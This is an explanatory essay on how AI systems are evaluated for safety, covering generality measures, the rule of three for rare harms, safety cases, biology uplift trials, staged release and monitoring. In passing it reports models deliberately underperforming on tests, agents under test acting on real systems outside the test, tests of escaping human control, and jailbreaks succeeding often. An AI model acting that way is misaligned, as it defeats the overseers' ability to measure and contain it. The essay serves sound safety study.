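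### Is generality worth measuring for its own sake?

Some researchers think these systems are valuable because of their breadth, which can't be measured by examining one context at a time. A person choosing an assistant doesn't know everything she will need next year, and may sensibly prefer one that does many things fairly well. Broad competence can also be evidence of how a model will perform in untested uses, particularly since models rank fairly consistently across tests once they have had equal preparation. The AI Act defines general-purpose models partly by their "significant generality", so regulators need some way to recognise it.

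In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the paper places the leading language models of its time at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$ as

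$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. This is another weighted sum over contexts, but here the weights come from simplicity. A world that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much, so noughts and crosses would count for vastly more than a clinic. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that the results also depend heavily on the choice of the programming language in which one measures the length.

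Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's proposal as a definition that leaves out its social goals and values. They also argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal. People use the term as though they agreed on its meaning, but they don't. OpenAI publicly defines AGI by economically valuable work, but press reports in December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft that defined it by profits of at least $100 billion. Vague goals also lead to weak experiments, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress. Since current work on AGI requires enormous computing power, a few large companies have a disproportionate influence on what the field pursues.

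They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and they consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the problems, and say they can't rule out that other attempts will succeed. But they reply that people value AGI as a goal mostly because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term now attracts so much hype that even careful researchers can't control how others use it.

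These are stronger reasons against making generality the goal than against measuring it. A hospital may want to know how many different jobs a nurse can do, even if versatility isn't the purpose of nursing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves ask researchers to define specific, measurable properties before arguing that those properties are desirable, and breadth can be one of them. An evaluator could collect new tasks from many settings and report the share on which a system reaches a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.4, Y passes in all three contexts and X in two, but with a pass mark of 0.5, each passes in two.

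A measure like this depends on which tasks the evaluator collects and where she sets the pass mark. If those choices are reasonable, a good result could justify trying Y on something new, such as explaining a tenancy agreement. To learn whether Y helps tenants, someone would still have to test whether they understand their rights better after using it than after asking a friend or reading the agreement themselves.

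## What about harms that must be prevented before anyone can measure them?

A tenant who gets bad advice about her lease can usually complain, and the developer can correct the system once evaluators have counted enough mistakes. Those remedies come too late if someone uses an AI system to help start an epidemic. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, informed people still disagree about this danger because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened.

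Even a perfectly conducted study of observed impact can give the wrong answer about such harms. Suppose each use of an AI system that plans laboratory experiments gives the user 1 unit of benefit but has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that does 10 million units of harm. The expected effect is a loss of 9 units per use. In a trial of 100,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster occurs, and the evaluators would then report a benefit of 1 unit per use. Otherwise, the trial would reveal the risk only after contributing to a disaster.

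### The rule of three

If a harm has probability $p$ in each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. The rule works when $n$ is above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can conclude only that the death rate is probably below 3%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out that after no events among $n$ patients, three events among the next $n$ would be quite possible.

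To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about three million uses without an event. If one event occurs, she needs about 4.7 million. A randomised comparison would need roughly 23.5 million uses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a system doubles a one-in-a-million risk.

A popular chatbot can reach three million uses within hours, but its developer would have to know what happened after each one. The rule also holds only if the system and its users stay the same. The count has to restart after an update, and an attacker who finds a way around a safeguard will use it repeatedly and may tell others. Three million uneventful conversations with ordinary people are therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do.

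### Does safety depend on the context?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, we have to specify a context before we can ask a meaningful question about safety. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and one of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The text of the email may be only a reminder that a deadline is near. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model writing the email has no access to. To make the model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

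They think biology is similar, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about bioengineering. They would put the main defences where attackers use a model's outputs, such as in email filters. They also want evaluators to assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond the risk already posed by existing models and other technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful regardless of how it is used. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another example, but withdrew it because a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think it is reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since this burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

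Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Suppose a share $q$ of some kind of request is malicious, answering a malicious request does extra harm $H$, and answering an honest one brings a benefit $B$. Refusing all such requests is worthwhile if

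$$qH > (1-q)B.$$

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, $H$ has to be about 10,000 times as large as $B$. Help with emails would not meet this condition, but detailed help with making a dangerous virus more contagious might. A developer can therefore have good reason to build a refusal into the model without knowing who is asking, as O'Keefe's position allows. But the size of $H$ depends on what the attacker could do without the model and what other defences exist, so the developer can't estimate it by studying the model alone.

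The argument for judging AI systems in context is weaker when the danger comes from the system's own actions. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it. A model that pursues the wrong goal may do so in many settings, which is a reason to test the model itself. Its permissions still affect how much damage it can do. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems outside the test, so a system may have effects beyond the context in which it is judged.

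### Joining upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, try to combine the two approaches. *Downstream* safety is their name for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, trace the faults that could cause it, and add safeguards. *Upstream* safety is the work AI developers do on a general model, such as testing whether it can escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

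Downstream engineers want to know where an AI system will be used because the setting affects which safeguards it needs. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomous functions before they approach. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, suggesting that many safety-critical settings may need simpler, specialised systems instead of general-purpose AI.

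Downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million operations, while attempts to get around a model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time in upstream tests. McDermid and colleagues say that whether this success rate is acceptable depends on the context, which upstream tests mostly leave out.

Engineers can reduce the testing they need by combining safeguards. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, both will miss a request only once in a million. Evaluators could check each safeguard's miss rate with about 3,000 dangerous test requests, instead of the three million needed to test the pair together. But if the second safeguard misses a tenth of the requests that get past the first, both fail once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. McDermid and colleagues worry about such *common mode failures*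 when one AI model checks another, because models that learned from the same data probably have similar weaknesses.

They propose a joint *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Its linked parts would cover the general-purpose model, the model adapted to a purpose, the whole system in its setting, and the ethical trade-offs. The people affected, or their representatives, would have to accept those trade-offs. Upstream tests might show, for example, that a model does worse on data unlike its training data. Downstream engineers would then investigate whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to make a self-driving car take a dangerous path.

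McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to translate general weaknesses into specific hazards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that an outside company may update the model after the deployer has completed its safety case. People may also discover new capabilities after release.

### How much does the system add to what an attacker can do?

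Researchers can't ethically wait for an attack, but they can measure whether a system makes people better at the tasks an attack would require. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this *harmful capability uplift* and define it as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the AI system, and the AI system by itself. If $H$ now stands for the performance of people without AI and $HAI$ for that of people with it, the uplift ratio is

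$$U = \frac{HAI}{H}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the system adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with it as without it. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. They set the standard this high because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Researchers who find no significant difference should also test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

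Most existing studies fall well short of this. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, with reported ratios between 0.94 and 2.5. The largest reported sample was 100 participants, and four evaluations did not give a sample size.

The ratio can mislead when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, as a sign that the system has created a new capability. Suppose nobody succeeds among 30 people without AI and one succeeds among 30 with it. The ratio is infinite, but if AI made no difference, the one successful person would still be in the AI group half the time. By the rule of three, the success rate without AI could be almost 10%.

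Researchers also have to use safe proxy tasks, such as making a harmless protein instead of a toxin. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on characteristics such as the expertise they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their example procedure, a correlation of 0.25 is enough to validate a proxy, even though such a proxy explains only about 6% of the variation in the other task. The procedure also requires measurements on the target task, which researchers can't collect if that task is too dangerous to attempt.

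### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models could help beginners do the practical work. Their trial is much larger than the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos.

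They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Participants received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

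Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

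The AI group did better on more detailed measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

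Both ranges end well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, so the trial is good evidence against an average effect that large for these novices and models. It does not rule out a doubling, which could matter a lot if many people tried. An average also can't show what the most capable or determined person could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

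The result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice leads more novices to succeed.

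The choice of proxy can change the conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy on written problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, so the two ratios don't contradict each other. But a developer who tested only written problems might greatly overestimate how much practical help its model gives.

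### Staged release, monitoring and early warnings

Someone who judges systems by their impact can still release them cautiously. In a *staged release*, a developer gives access to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public, citing the model's cybersecurity abilities, then released a version with safeguards two months later. The rule of three shows what a developer can learn at each stage.

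| Uses without a harmful event | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 330 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

Staged release is a good way to catch common, reversible problems, and it gives others time to strengthen their defences. It is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because a developer will probably choose early users it trusts. It also depends on the developer being able to withdraw access, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

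Monitoring lets a developer look for misuse while people are using the system. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that detection matters more than prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account. If a fraudster needs 100 conversations to rob 100 people, closing his account after ten prevents 90% of the harm. Closing the account comes too late if a single conversation is enough to cause a disaster.

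Monitoring is more useful against rare disasters when the developer looks for attempts rather than completed harm. McDermid and colleagues suggest defining an incident as an event that triggers a safeguard, even if other safeguards prevent any injury. Such near misses are much more common than disasters, so evaluators can learn from them sooner. But evaluators can count only the attempts that a safeguard detects, and they can't monitor a model that someone runs privately.

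Developers can also keep using capability tests as warnings. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. High test scores influenced such decisions. A low score can be reassuring if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately underperform. A high score is a reason to study people using the model, because the score doesn't show how much the model would help them.

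Vaccaro and colleagues hope to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers don't need a new human trial for every version. This would require results from many models, and the prediction could still fail for a model that helps people in a new way. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent must either hold back the model or admit to releasing it anyway.

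Warnings are especially useful because trials take a long time. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. A developer that relied on a trial like theirs would have to delay a release by months or release without the results. A developer that treats a high test score as a warning can add safeguards immediately and relax them later if an independent trial rules out a dangerous amount of uplift.
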